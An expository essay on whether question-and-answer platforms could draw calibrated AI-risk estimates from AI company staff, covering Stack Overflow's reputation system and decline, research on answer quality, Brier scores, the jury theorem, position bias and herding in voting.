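# Question-and-answer platforms and honest risk estimates from AI company staff

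## Question-and-answer platforms and the request put to AI company staff

Social question-answering sites let users post questions, answer other users' questions and rate the answers. Examples include Stack Exchange, Quora, the Chinese site Zhihu and the former Yahoo! Answers. Answerers range from beginners to specialists, and most sites use votes, the asker's choice and a points system to decide which answers visitors see first.

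The same mechanisms might also help get honest, well-calibrated estimates of AI risk from people who work at AI companies, though this is harder. (Well-calibrated means that of the events someone gives a 20% chance, about one in five happens.) Nobody appears to have published a study of a platform used in this way, so the case for it rests on analogy with ordinary question-and-answer sites and on evidence from forecasting and from surveys of AI researchers.

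### From question to ranked answers

Suppose a programmer cannot get a piece of code to run and posts the problem on Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network. Anyone may answer, whatever their training. One user replies within ten minutes with a quick fix, and another writes a longer answer the next day that explains the cause. The asker tries the quick fix, finds that it works and clicks a checkmark beside it to make it the accepted answer, meaning the one that solved the problem. Over the next few years, other programmers with the same problem find the page and vote. The quick fix gets three upvotes, while the longer answer gets twelve upvotes and one downvote.

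On the scale in Stack Overflow's *What is reputation*, a help page for the company's workplace product, the author of an answer gains 10 points for each upvote, loses 2 for each downvote, and gains 15 if the answer is accepted. The quick fix therefore earns its author 45 points and the longer answer earns 118. A user's total is their reputation score, which the company describes as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Voters also lose a point when they downvote an answer, but not when they upvote one. Users can gain at most 200 points a day from votes, and points for accepted answers don't count toward that limit. Users with high scores get extra powers over the site, which can include many of the moderators' tools.

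According to Stack Overflow, votes are meant to raise good content and lower incorrect content, and to give more authority to people who consistently contribute something useful. Acceptance is a much narrower signal, which Stack Overflow says means that an answer worked for the asker personally. Many askers never accept an answer, or don't move the checkmark when a better one arrives later.

The asker's choice and the votes can favor different answers, so the site has to decide which to show first. *Why can't I accept my own answer* (2008), written in Stack Overflow's first months, gives the founders' position that askers choose which answer to accept but that answers are sorted by votes by default, because many askers would be "drive-bys" who ask once and vanish. In practice, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page for years, regardless of its votes, and stopped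 doing so in September 2021. In the example above, the longer answer now appears first, where previously the quick fix would have.

The company offered the same change to the other sites in its network. Mathematics, Physics and Politics dropped the pin, while Code Review, Puzzling and Super User kept it. One participant wrote that the Skeptics site, where people ask whether some public claim is true, had requested the change years earlier because accepting an answer made little sense there. A programmer can test an answer by running the code, but someone who asks whether a claim is true usually has no such test, and neither does someone who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is.

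### Open, expert-only and paid sites

Gazan (2011), in *Social Q&A*, reviewed the first decade of research on question-and-answer sites. The review dates the form to 2002, when the South Korean company NHN launched Knowledge-iN as part of its search engine Naver. The first American site, Answerbag, followed in 2003. Yahoo! Answers launched in December 2005 and made the form popular, with a reported peak of 62 million monthly visitors in the United States in 2010. Gazan uses earlier researchers' working definition of such a site as one that has a way to ask questions in ordinary language, a public place for replies, and a community around both.

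Unlike older services, these sites let anyone answer. On an expert-only service, such as a library's online reference desk, the operator chooses the answerers, so a reader who trusts the operator has little need for votes. On an open site, nobody vouches for answerers in advance. Users build a reputation through other users' ratings, and some sites turned this into a title, such as "Top Contributor" on Yahoo! Answers. Gazan explains that the open model assumes that, with enough unknown answerers, their combined opinions will at some point equal or surpass what the traditional channels provide.

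Paid sites work on a third principle, payment by the asker, who on Google Answers named the price. Most Google Answers users posted one or two questions and never came back, whereas Yahoo! Answers, which was free and rewarded people with points, had far more active and regular users. Studies at first disagreed about whether higher prices brought better answers. Harper and colleagues found that quality rose with price. Chen, Ho and Kim found that higher prices brought longer answers but not better ones, and that answerers with higher reputations gave better answers. Jeon, Kim and Chen reanalysed both data sets and traced the conflict to how each team had handled unanswered questions. They concluded that price affects whether a question gets an answer but not how good the answer is.

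Yahoo! Answers dominates the research on question-and-answer platforms, partly because of its size and partly because the company let researchers download some of its data. In most cases researchers could not contact the users, so they inferred satisfaction and motive from ratings and activity logs. They could see what people posted and how others voted, but seldom what anyone privately believed. This limits any work that builds on the research, including its application to AI company employees, whose private beliefs are what one would most like to know.

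Gazan ended by suggesting that sites relying on peer ratings might shrink or close, as expert-only and paid sites had in the few years since Yahoo! Answers appeared.

### What AI did to the platforms

Fifteen years later, the doubt seems justified, at least for the largest programming site. Using the network's public database, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that users posted about 207,000 new questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals of 2.18 million in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

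AI explains only part of the decline, because the monthly count had already fallen to about 109,000, close to half its peak, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many users blame the site's rough tone. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, received no response or got a negative score without explanation. But the tone had been rough for years, so it is a poor explanation for the sudden drop from well over a million questions in 2022 to about a twelfth of that in 2025.

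It is less clear who left. Researchers at Beijing Normal University studied seven Stack Exchange communities. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports their finding that once ChatGPT was available, newcomers to the sites whose questions AI handles best became only a little more than half as likely to be active a year later, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputation scores began to withdraw at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The two findings may be compatible, since a regular can stay active and still answer far fewer questions. If both hold, the sites are losing newcomers who might have become experts, and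 their current experts are contributing less.

Stack Overflow disputes claims that it is dying. In an October 2026 post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president of community conceded that 64% of respondents to the company's developer survey now visit less often for simple questions. But she wrote that developers also report asking harder questions and using the site to check what an AI has told them. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Respondents probably like the site more than most developers do, so the true share who visit less often for simple questions may well be higher.

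The company has also been changing what the site is for. In its March round-up, Stack Overflow (2026) announced that all users could post open-ended questions, and it has since launched a test version of a knowledge exchange for AI agents. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) that Quora has changed further, becoming a service that gathers AI models in one place, and that the online education company Chegg has lost 99% of its peak market value.

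Given this history, a new platform aimed at AI company staff cannot count on the crowd of passing users who did the voting on older sites. But the questions that moved to chatbots were mostly ones already answered in public text. Most of what employees have seen inside a company is not in public text, so a chatbot is a poor substitute for asking them.

### What outsiders want from staff

Here, "staff" means current employees of companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general models of the day. Outsiders want staff to describe, among other things, what unreleased models can do. A company trains and tests a model before releasing it, and during that time its employees may be almost the only people who have seen the results.

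Another question is how much AI already speeds up AI research. Many researchers most fear a scenario in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow or contain, so an early measurement would be very valuable. Staff can compare how long a task takes them now with how long it took a year ago, and some can check the company's records.

Asking about the chance of catastrophe is different, because nobody has observed it. Staff may have indirect evidence, such as which safety tests went badly, what the company plans to build next, and how much attention warnings get when a deadline is near. This evidence plausibly helps them forecast, though it is less obvious how much.

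Some AI company staff already volunteer risk estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

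Axios reports other figures alongside this one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The four people were not all answering the same question. Here, a risk estimate means the probability that a stated harm or dangerous capability will occur by a stated date. As Axios reports them, only Hubinger's figure has both a definite harm and a date. Things can go very badly without human extinction, and readers can infer little about the next ten years from a chance of extinction with no deadline. Axios adds that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, in which case the speaker may not mean it as a probability at all.

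The audience for such numbers has grown well beyond the field. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. Investors were weighing a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Hubinger's post struck many readers as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of the listing. All of these people would have to use the number itself, whereas a programmer can try an answer, see that it works and forget who wrote it. A legislator who hears 10% from someone who privately believes 2%, or 30%, will weigh a ban against the wrong risk and may never find out.

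### The transfer argument

The hope is that a question-and-answer platform could draw out and sort what staff know. The full argument has five premises.

1. Staff know something about AI risk that outsiders do not.
2. They will say it frankly on the platform.
3. Other users can tell better answers from worse ones.
4. Standing on the platform comes to follow accuracy.
5. The ranking of the answers, or some combination of them, yields a calibrated figure.

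If all five hold, a question-and-answer platform would produce calibrated risk estimates from staff. This is called the transfer argument because it applies a method used for one kind of question to another. The platform would combine features of existing types. Only staff could supply the inside knowledge, as on an expert-only site, while a wider group would provide the votes and points, as on an open one.

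The fifth premise is that at least one rule for combining employees' answers into a single figure gives probabilities that match how often the events happen. Ordinary platforms have nothing quite like this. Suppose someone asks for the probability that a certain kind of AI disaster happens before 2031, and five employees answer 1%, 3%, 10%, 10% and 40%, each with reasons. Stack Overflow would put the answer with the most votes first, and most visitors would read only that one. If voters liked the reasoning behind the 3% answer best, 3% would be the figure most visitors saw. The average of the five answers is 12.8%, more than four times as high, and the middle answer is 10%. Somebody has to decide which of these counts as the platform's figure.

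Later sections examine how well the evidence supports the premises and discuss possible fixes, such as combining anonymity with proof of employment, or paying for accuracy.

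## Answer quality and calibration

The third premise of the transfer argument is that other users can tell better answers from worse ones. On a programming site, a better answer is mostly one that helps the asker more. A risk estimate also needs a number that readers can rely on, and even a very helpful answer may contain one that is badly off. Researchers have measured helpfulness on question-and-answer sites since the 2000s, but forecasters measure the reliability of probabilities quite differently.

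### How researchers measure a good answer

The easiest measure of answer quality to collect is the asker's own judgment. Shah and Pomerantz, whose 2010 study Gazan describes, counted an answer on Yahoo! Answers as the best if the asker had picked it and given it at least three points. They took a small set of questions with at least five answers each and had five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate each answer on 13 criteria. The workers' ratings agreed strongly with the askers' choices. An asker's choice therefore reflects more than personal taste, though the workers weren't specialists either and could have shared the askers' mistakes.

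Other teams use outside judges. Agichtein, Castillo and colleagues (2008), in *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media*, used editors' grades for 6,665 questions and 8,366 question-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers. The editors judged whether each text was well formed, readable, useful and interesting, and whether answers were correct. On a sample of 300 questions, their ratings agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Roughly a quarter of the questions asked for an opinion, so correctness may not have meant much for their answers.

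Bian, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to Recognize Reliable Users and Content in Social Media*, preferred a definition of quality that puts less weight on form and style. They score an answer between 0 and 1 for how responsive, accurate and comprehensive it is. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being true.

*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (Harper and colleagues, 2008) compared whole sites. According to the University of Minnesota's announcement, *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), the researchers posed 126 questions asking for facts, opinions and advice, and a panel judged the replies. Google Answers gave the best answers when the asker paid $10 or more, and these were long and detailed, with many links. Yahoo! Answers, which was free, did as well as Google Answers at $3 and better than reference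 librarians and an ask-an-expert site. The later reanalysis cast doubt on the effect of price, but the free site's advantage over the librarians doesn't depend on that effect. This result is encouraging for open sites, although 126 questions is a small sample for comparing several services.

Askers care about more than information. Kim and Oh, also in Gazan's review, sorted the comments that askers left when choosing an answer. Comments about feelings, such as gratitude, sympathy and humor, were the most common, ahead of comments about content or usefulness. Kim (2010) interviewed 36 active Yahoo! Answers users about how they decided what to believe. Their criteria concerned both the message and its source and, in Gazan's summary, ranged from accuracy and expertise to spelling and tone.

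Health questions give a better test of whether ordinary users can recognize a good answer, because researchers can compare their ratings with those of people who have relevant training. For *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), Sanghee Oh and colleagues asked 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of Yahoo! Answers to rate 400 health answers from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including accuracy, politeness, confidence and effort. The librarians and nurses gave similar ratings, which were lower than the users' on most criteria. Oh's poster on the same comparison, also titled *Quality of Health Answers in Social Q&A*, reports no significant difference between the three groups on politeness or empathy.

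Chu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, had nurses and library professionals judge 238 answers in English and Chinese. The professionals rated 46% as poor. Only 60% of the answers that users had picked as best matched the professionals' choice, though that is probably better than picking at random. The same check would be harder to run on answers about AI catastrophe, since no profession has a record of getting such questions right.

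### What predicts a high rating

Agichtein and colleagues also trained a program to separate high-quality answers from the rest. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random high-quality answer above a random lesser one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version scored 0.878 using only the text, including its grammar, punctuation and readability. Data on how users had answered and voted for one another scored 0.623 alone, and adding it to the text didn't improve the result. Answer length was the strongest single predictor, and the answerer's record of thumbs-up votes and best answers also helped.

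However, length is a poor basis for rewarding answers. In Chen, Ho and Kim's *Knowledge Market Design* (2010), higher prices produced longer answers but not better ones. Length may therefore correlate with quality on a site where nobody is trying to write long answers, but stop doing so once answerers know that length is rewarded.

Fichman compared four sites in *A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites* (2011) and found that several answers together were more complete and easier to verify than a single answer, but not more accurate. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), a study of Stack Overflow, attributes the lack of improvement in accuracy to answers that contradicted each other.

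In earlier work on Answerbag, Gazan found that users also tended to give higher ratings to "synthesists", who give links and supporting evidence but claim no expertise, than to "specialists", who claim expertise and give no evidence. Preferring visible evidence is usually sensible, but it could work against AI company staff, whose best evidence is often confidential. An employee who writes "I have seen the test results and I'm worried" is a specialist in this sense, and might well get fewer votes than an outsider who knows less but links to a dozen public papers.

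Shah and Pomerantz's models predicted the best answer with roughly 80% to 85% accuracy. If the researchers counted accuracy answer by answer, a rule that labels every answer "not the best" would achieve most of that, since it is right 80% of the time when a question has five answers and only one can be the best. Adamic and colleagues reached 62% on a Yahoo! Answers sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen answers, where the same rule would be right only half the time. On Stack Overflow, *Knowledge fixation and accretion* found that the order in which answers arrived predicted acceptance better than their length did.

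### Calibration and the Brier score

One can check a person's calibration by grouping their forecasts by stated probability and comparing each probability with the share of those events that happened. If the person is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they gave a 20% chance will have happened, and likewise for 50% and 90%.

Being calibrated can take very little skill. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a resident who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good forecasting also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, and inside knowledge should help most with this. An employee who has seen how an unreleased model performs should be better than an outsider at saying which dangers are near.

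The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. For each event, one takes the stated probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

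Suppose that two of ten events happen. Someone who says 20% each time has a squared error of 0.64 on each of the two events that happened and 0.04 on each of the other eight, for an average score of 0.16. Someone who says 0% each time has an error of 1 on each of the two events and no error on the rest, for an average score of 0.20, which is worse. Yet an asker who came back after each event to accept the answer that had fitted it best would choose the second person's answer eight times out of ten.

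Two more forecasters show how calibration and separation can come apart.

| Forecasts for the ten events | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% for four events, two of which happen; 0% for the other six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 40% for the two that happen; 10% for the other eight | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

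Events given the same probability form a group. The calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that happened, averaged over all ten events. Separation is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 20%, averaged the same way. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the separation, plus 0.16. The 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, and depends only on how common the events are.

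The forecaster in the bottom row has the best score despite being badly calibrated, because every event this person gave a 40% chance happened and no event given a 10% chance did. With a long enough track record, a reader could learn to raise this person's high numbers and lower the low ones. No such correction would help with the person who always says 20%, because those forecasts don't distinguish events that happen from events that don't. AI company staff could resemble the forecaster in the bottom row, knowing which risks are larger but giving unreliable numbers for how large they are. In that case the right response would be to adjust their numbers, which requires knowing the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

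### Confident and hedged answers

If someone asks whether a company's next model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, one employee might reply "No, it won't" and another "Probably not, but it might." If the second employee has good reasons for doubt, a forecaster would prefer the second reply, or would at least want to turn it into a number, but readers may not share that preference.

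*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of explanations written by AI models, cites earlier work finding that hedged wording lowered readers' trust and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong. If voters react the same way, the flat "no" has an advantage regardless of its accuracy.

Experiments on advice are more encouraging. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers, depending on the study. Participants thought better of confident advisers than of those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't mind advice that was itself uncertain, such as a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When participants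 chose between advisers, most were inclined to choose one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked hearing from an adviser who seemed confident.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of the studies they describe, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

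These results are consistent if readers penalize self-doubt more than uncertainty about the outcome. "I'm not sure, maybe 20%" prompts the reader to look for someone who is sure, while "The chance is 20%" sounds like knowledge. That would help a risk platform, which could ask for the number in a separate box and leave less room for apologetic wording. But this explanation is an inference from experiments on advice, in which participants weren't voting on a public site and the forecasts weren't about catastrophes.

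People also read numbers in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected ratings of how certain various sentences sound. Five people rated "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", and their scores ranged from 45 to 65 out of 100. If an employee writes that a disaster "might" happen, readers can infer quite different probabilities, and nobody can calculate a Brier score because the forecast doesn't include a numerical probability.

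Hedges help readers when they are attached to the right statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers hedged only the statements they knew were wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct statements went from 79% to 74%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. The researchers also tried placing hedges using a measure of the AI's own uncertainty. This missed some errors, and acceptance of those errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Misplaced hedges also lowered people's ratings of how correct the statements were. One explanation for the increased acceptance of missed errors is that when a speaker hedges some statements, listeners assume the rest are safe. If so, an employee who hedges about the wrong risks could mislead readers more than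 one who never hedges.

### A forecast that no outcome can refute

Suppose no AI disaster happens before 2031. The five employees who gave it probabilities of 1%, 3%, 10%, 10% and 40% would then have squared errors of 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16. The employee who said 1% would have the best score of the five, though an answer of 0% would have scored even better. When a disaster doesn't happen, the lowest estimate always gets the best score, whatever the real danger was.

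The quiet years did not prove any of the five wrong, either. An event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time. The quiet years are evidence, but rather weak evidence. They were 99% likely if the first employee was right and 90% likely if the true chance was 10%, so they favor 1% over 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 52%.

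Many similar events would help, and rare events would require more of them than common ones. If 2 events in 100 happen, someone who always says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and someone who always says 0% gets 0.02. The scores are nearly the same, although only the first person gave any warning.

Readers can still criticize a single forecast, for example by checking it against the same person's other probabilities. Someone who gives a 10% chance that superintelligence causes human extinction within ten years can't consistently give only a 5% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time. This check finds contradictions, but consistent probabilities can still be far too high or too low.

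The other is to ask the same person resolvable questions, which an agreed observation will settle at a known time. An employee might give a probability that a named model will pass a certain test by June. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know something about the person's calibration. They would still have to make the large assumption that it carries over from test results a few months away to disasters years away. Even so, this method is probably better than judging the disaster forecast by how sure its author sounds.

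### A good explanation with a bad number

An answer may also explain the issue well but give a poor estimate. Readers are likely to upvote it anyway, if ordinary sites are any guide. Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because these were comprehensive and well written, and overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, but the study is still useful evidence about readers. Readers can often test an answer to a programming question, whereas it is presumably harder to notice that a risk estimate of 3% should have been 15%.

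One can reply that this matters less than it seems, because the reasoning in an answer helps readers even when nobody can score its probability. Suppose an employee gives a 40% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 and explains it in three steps: a 60% chance that models become capable enough, a 50% chance that someone then gets past the safeguards, and a 40% chance that the resulting attack succeeds. These multiply to 12%, so a careful reader can see that the overall estimate of 40% is wrong by the employee's own account. A security specialist who thinks the last step has only a 10% chance can substitute that and get 3%. Readers given only the overall estimate could not check or adjust it in this way. Some of the steps may also become resolvable questions long before 2030.

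The reply is right about readers who have the time and knowledge to use the reasoning. For them, a frank account of which safety tests failed may be more useful than any probability, and it may be the main thing a question-and-answer platform could get from staff. The reply is less convincing for a legislator who wants one figure to weigh against the downsides of a ban and can't judge the steps. Employees may also be unable to publish their most important reasons. A persuasive explanation can make a bad number both easier to correct and more believable.

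Chu and colleagues faced a related problem with health answers, which mix medical information with emotional support, and recommended separating the two so that the medical part could get stricter checks. A risk platform could similarly let readers vote on the explanation and keep the probability in a separate field that votes don't affect. Votes would reward clear writing and useful evidence, which readers can judge to some extent, and the platform would later check the probabilities against outcomes where there are any.

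## Votes, accepted answers and ranking

Letting users vote on explanations makes sense only if a crowd of voters can judge them well. The classic argument that it can comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied juries. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each juror independently picks the right one with probability p. For an odd number of jurors n, the chance that the majority is right is

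P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k larger than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. If p is above one half, this chance grows with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, a majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 jurors about 98% of the time.

This result is called the jury theorem, and it fails badly when its conditions aren't met. If each juror has a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority of 101 jurors is right only about 2% of the time, so a bigger crowd does worse. The jurors' judgments must also be independent. If all the jurors rely on the same report, and it misleads them 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time however many jurors there are. Voters on a website also need to have read the answers they are choosing between, and a website can't guarantee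 this the way a court more or less can.

Programmers who can run the code in an answer are plausibly right more than half the time, at least about whether it works. There is also some evidence that votes respond to the content of answers when readers can check them. In an experiment described below, paid workers, most of them in English-speaking countries, chose the best answers to questions about English usage, such as the difference between "nope" and "no". A fluent speaker can test such an answer by ear. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) averaged out the effect of each answer's position on the page and found that much the same answers were popular in two separate groups of workers. The correlation was 0.67 when workers saw two answers and 0.80 when they saw eight. The workers were responding to something in the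 text, in this case probably its quality, but real sites don't average out the effect of position.

### The top of the page

Position bias is the tendency to read and vote for whatever a site displays first, regardless of its quality. In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues looked for it in 250 Stack Exchange communities, using about five million posts and 23 million votes from 2009 to 2014. They reconstructed the page as it was just before each vote or acceptance, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the chosen answer from about a dozen attributes, including the author's reputation, the number of links, and readability.

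An answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question mattered most. The raw number of words had a slightly negative effect, so voters seem to favor an answer that fills more of the screen than the other answers, rather than simply a long one. Links, readability and the author's reputation hardly mattered.

Both effects grew as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people stop comparing answers on a long page and fall back on shortcuts, though the researchers can't rule out that lazier voters arrive later. Over half the questions on these sites had one answer or none, so answer order wasn't a problem for them. But a question about the chance of an AI catastrophe would probably attract dozens of answers, and votes depend most on layout when there are many answers.

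Acceptance was a worse sign of quality than votes. Askers relied on an answer's position and the screen space it took up even more than voters did, perhaps because voters must first earn some reputation, while askers need no experience. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although usually only the checkmark had changed.

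All of this evidence is observational, and answer quality could explain some of it. Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so the top answer is often the best one, and people who vote for it may be right. Separating the effect of position from that of quality requires an experiment that changes the order of the answers without changing the answers themselves.

In the later study, 270 workers saw answers in random order with no scores, and another 228 saw answers sorted by made-up scores that they believed came from earlier readers. Workers who saw eight answers preferred those near the top even without scores. With made-up scores, the top half of the list got 68% of the choices, although those answers were there by chance. Workers who saw only two answers and no scores preferred the second, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

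The second test used a change Stack Exchange made in August 2009, when it began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. On Stack Overflow pages with 15 answers, the older of two tied answers got about 45% of the pair's votes when it was always listed first, and about 35% when the order was random. Random order still put it first half the time, so its share when listed second must have been about 25%, which means that moving up one place nearly doubled its share.

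Burghardt and colleagues also compared the made-up rankings with real ones from Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. With two answers, real voters chose the top one about as often as the workers had, even though the real order was supposed to reflect quality. With eight answers, real voters favored the top one more strongly than the workers had, so quality may affect votes there. The workers were paid strangers rather than community members, so the match is at most suggestive. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly vote for the top answer because it is better.

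### Why more voters don't help

A small model shows how position bias breaks the jury theorem. Suppose that a page has two answers and the worse one arrived first and sits on top. Of all visitors, 80% read only the top answer and 20% read only the lower one. People who read the worse answer upvote it half the time, and people who read the better one upvote it 60% of the time. Per visitor, the two answers gain

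- worse answer, on top: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 votes
- better answer, below: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 votes

After 1,000 visitors, the expected totals are 400 votes for the worse answer and 120 for the better one, so a site that sorts by votes keeps the worse answer on top. Extra voters correct mistakes in Condorcet's jury, but here they make the worse answer's lead look more convincing. Improving the better answer wouldn't move it to the top, because even if everyone who read it upvoted it, it would gain only 0.20 votes per visitor.

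The 80/20 split is invented, and it is harsher than the doubling on Stack Overflow. With a milder split, a much better answer can climb the ranking. But posting order would still be a concern on a risk platform, because outsiders with a ready opinion can post within minutes, while an employee who has to work out what is confidential may take a week. If so, answers from people with inside knowledge would usually start at the bottom.

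The effect of an answer's position is also hard to separate from the effect of its existing votes. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to measure both in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, using three Stack Exchange sites covering English, mathematics and computer use (Super User). A good answer attracts votes both early and late, so early votes will predict later ones even if nobody looks at the score. The researchers therefore needed something that changes an answer's early votes without changing its quality.

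The researchers used the timing of answers, because an answer that arrives sooner has longer to collect votes, whatever its merits. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from how quickly it arrived and whether it was first, second or later in line. They then checked how well these predictions, which in theory reflect only timing, explained later votes. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. In the estimates below, early votes are the first 5% of the votes on a question's answers, and larger numbers mean a stronger effect on later votes.

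| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variable | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression appears to have overestimated the influence of early votes by about a factor of two, presumably because it attributed some of the effect of answer quality to the votes. On the English and Super User sites, it also underestimated the effect of an answer's position. Both effects were still substantial after the correction.

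These estimates assume that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position. No data can confirm this, and it may be false. Earlier research on Stack Overflow found that people who answer first tend to have higher reputations, so early answers may simply be better. Dev and colleagues adjusted for answerers' reputations but admit that reputation is a poor measure of expertise.

### Following the crowd

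Herding is voting under the influence of what others have already said. The best evidence on it comes from a randomized experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, published in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on a large news-discussion site. The researchers randomly chose which comments started with an artificially good or bad rating, so the groups were of equal quality on average.

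A favorable first rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate favorably and raised final ratings by 25% on average. An unfavorable first rating had no lasting effect because, although some people added more unfavorable ratings, others countered with favorable ones. Taylor (2013), a co-author, adds in a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the altered ratings drew more voters overall, but the team found little sign that they drew a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from the same kinds of people changing their opinion.

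Undeserved upvotes affect an answer's score for longer than undeserved downvotes do. A company that wanted its reassuring answer to do well would need only a few friendly employees to upvote it in the first hour. Duncan Watts, who had earlier studied social influence, wondered whether the asymmetry was specific to a site whose users were generous with upvotes, and one experiment can't settle that.

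Herding also depended on the subject. The researchers found it under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under IT, economics, "fun" or "general news". People may rely on the crowd where they can't check a claim themselves, though this doesn't explain the results for "fun" and "general news" very well. If the explanation is even partly right, votes on forecasts of AI catastrophe would be prone to herding, as votes on politics were, because readers can't check those forecasts themselves.

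The experiment with made-up scores seems to point the other way, because Burghardt and colleagues found that scores had no significant effect once they accounted for position. But the answer with the higher score always appeared higher on the page, so the experiment could not fully separate the effects of score and position. Scores also seemed to discourage people from reading on, as workers who saw them moved their mouse over later answers about 5% less. Visible scores may do most of their damage by making the lower half of the page seem safe to skip.

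### Two checks against the truth

These studies show that votes respond to things other than quality. Measuring how often votes end up wrong requires answers whose quality can be established independently.

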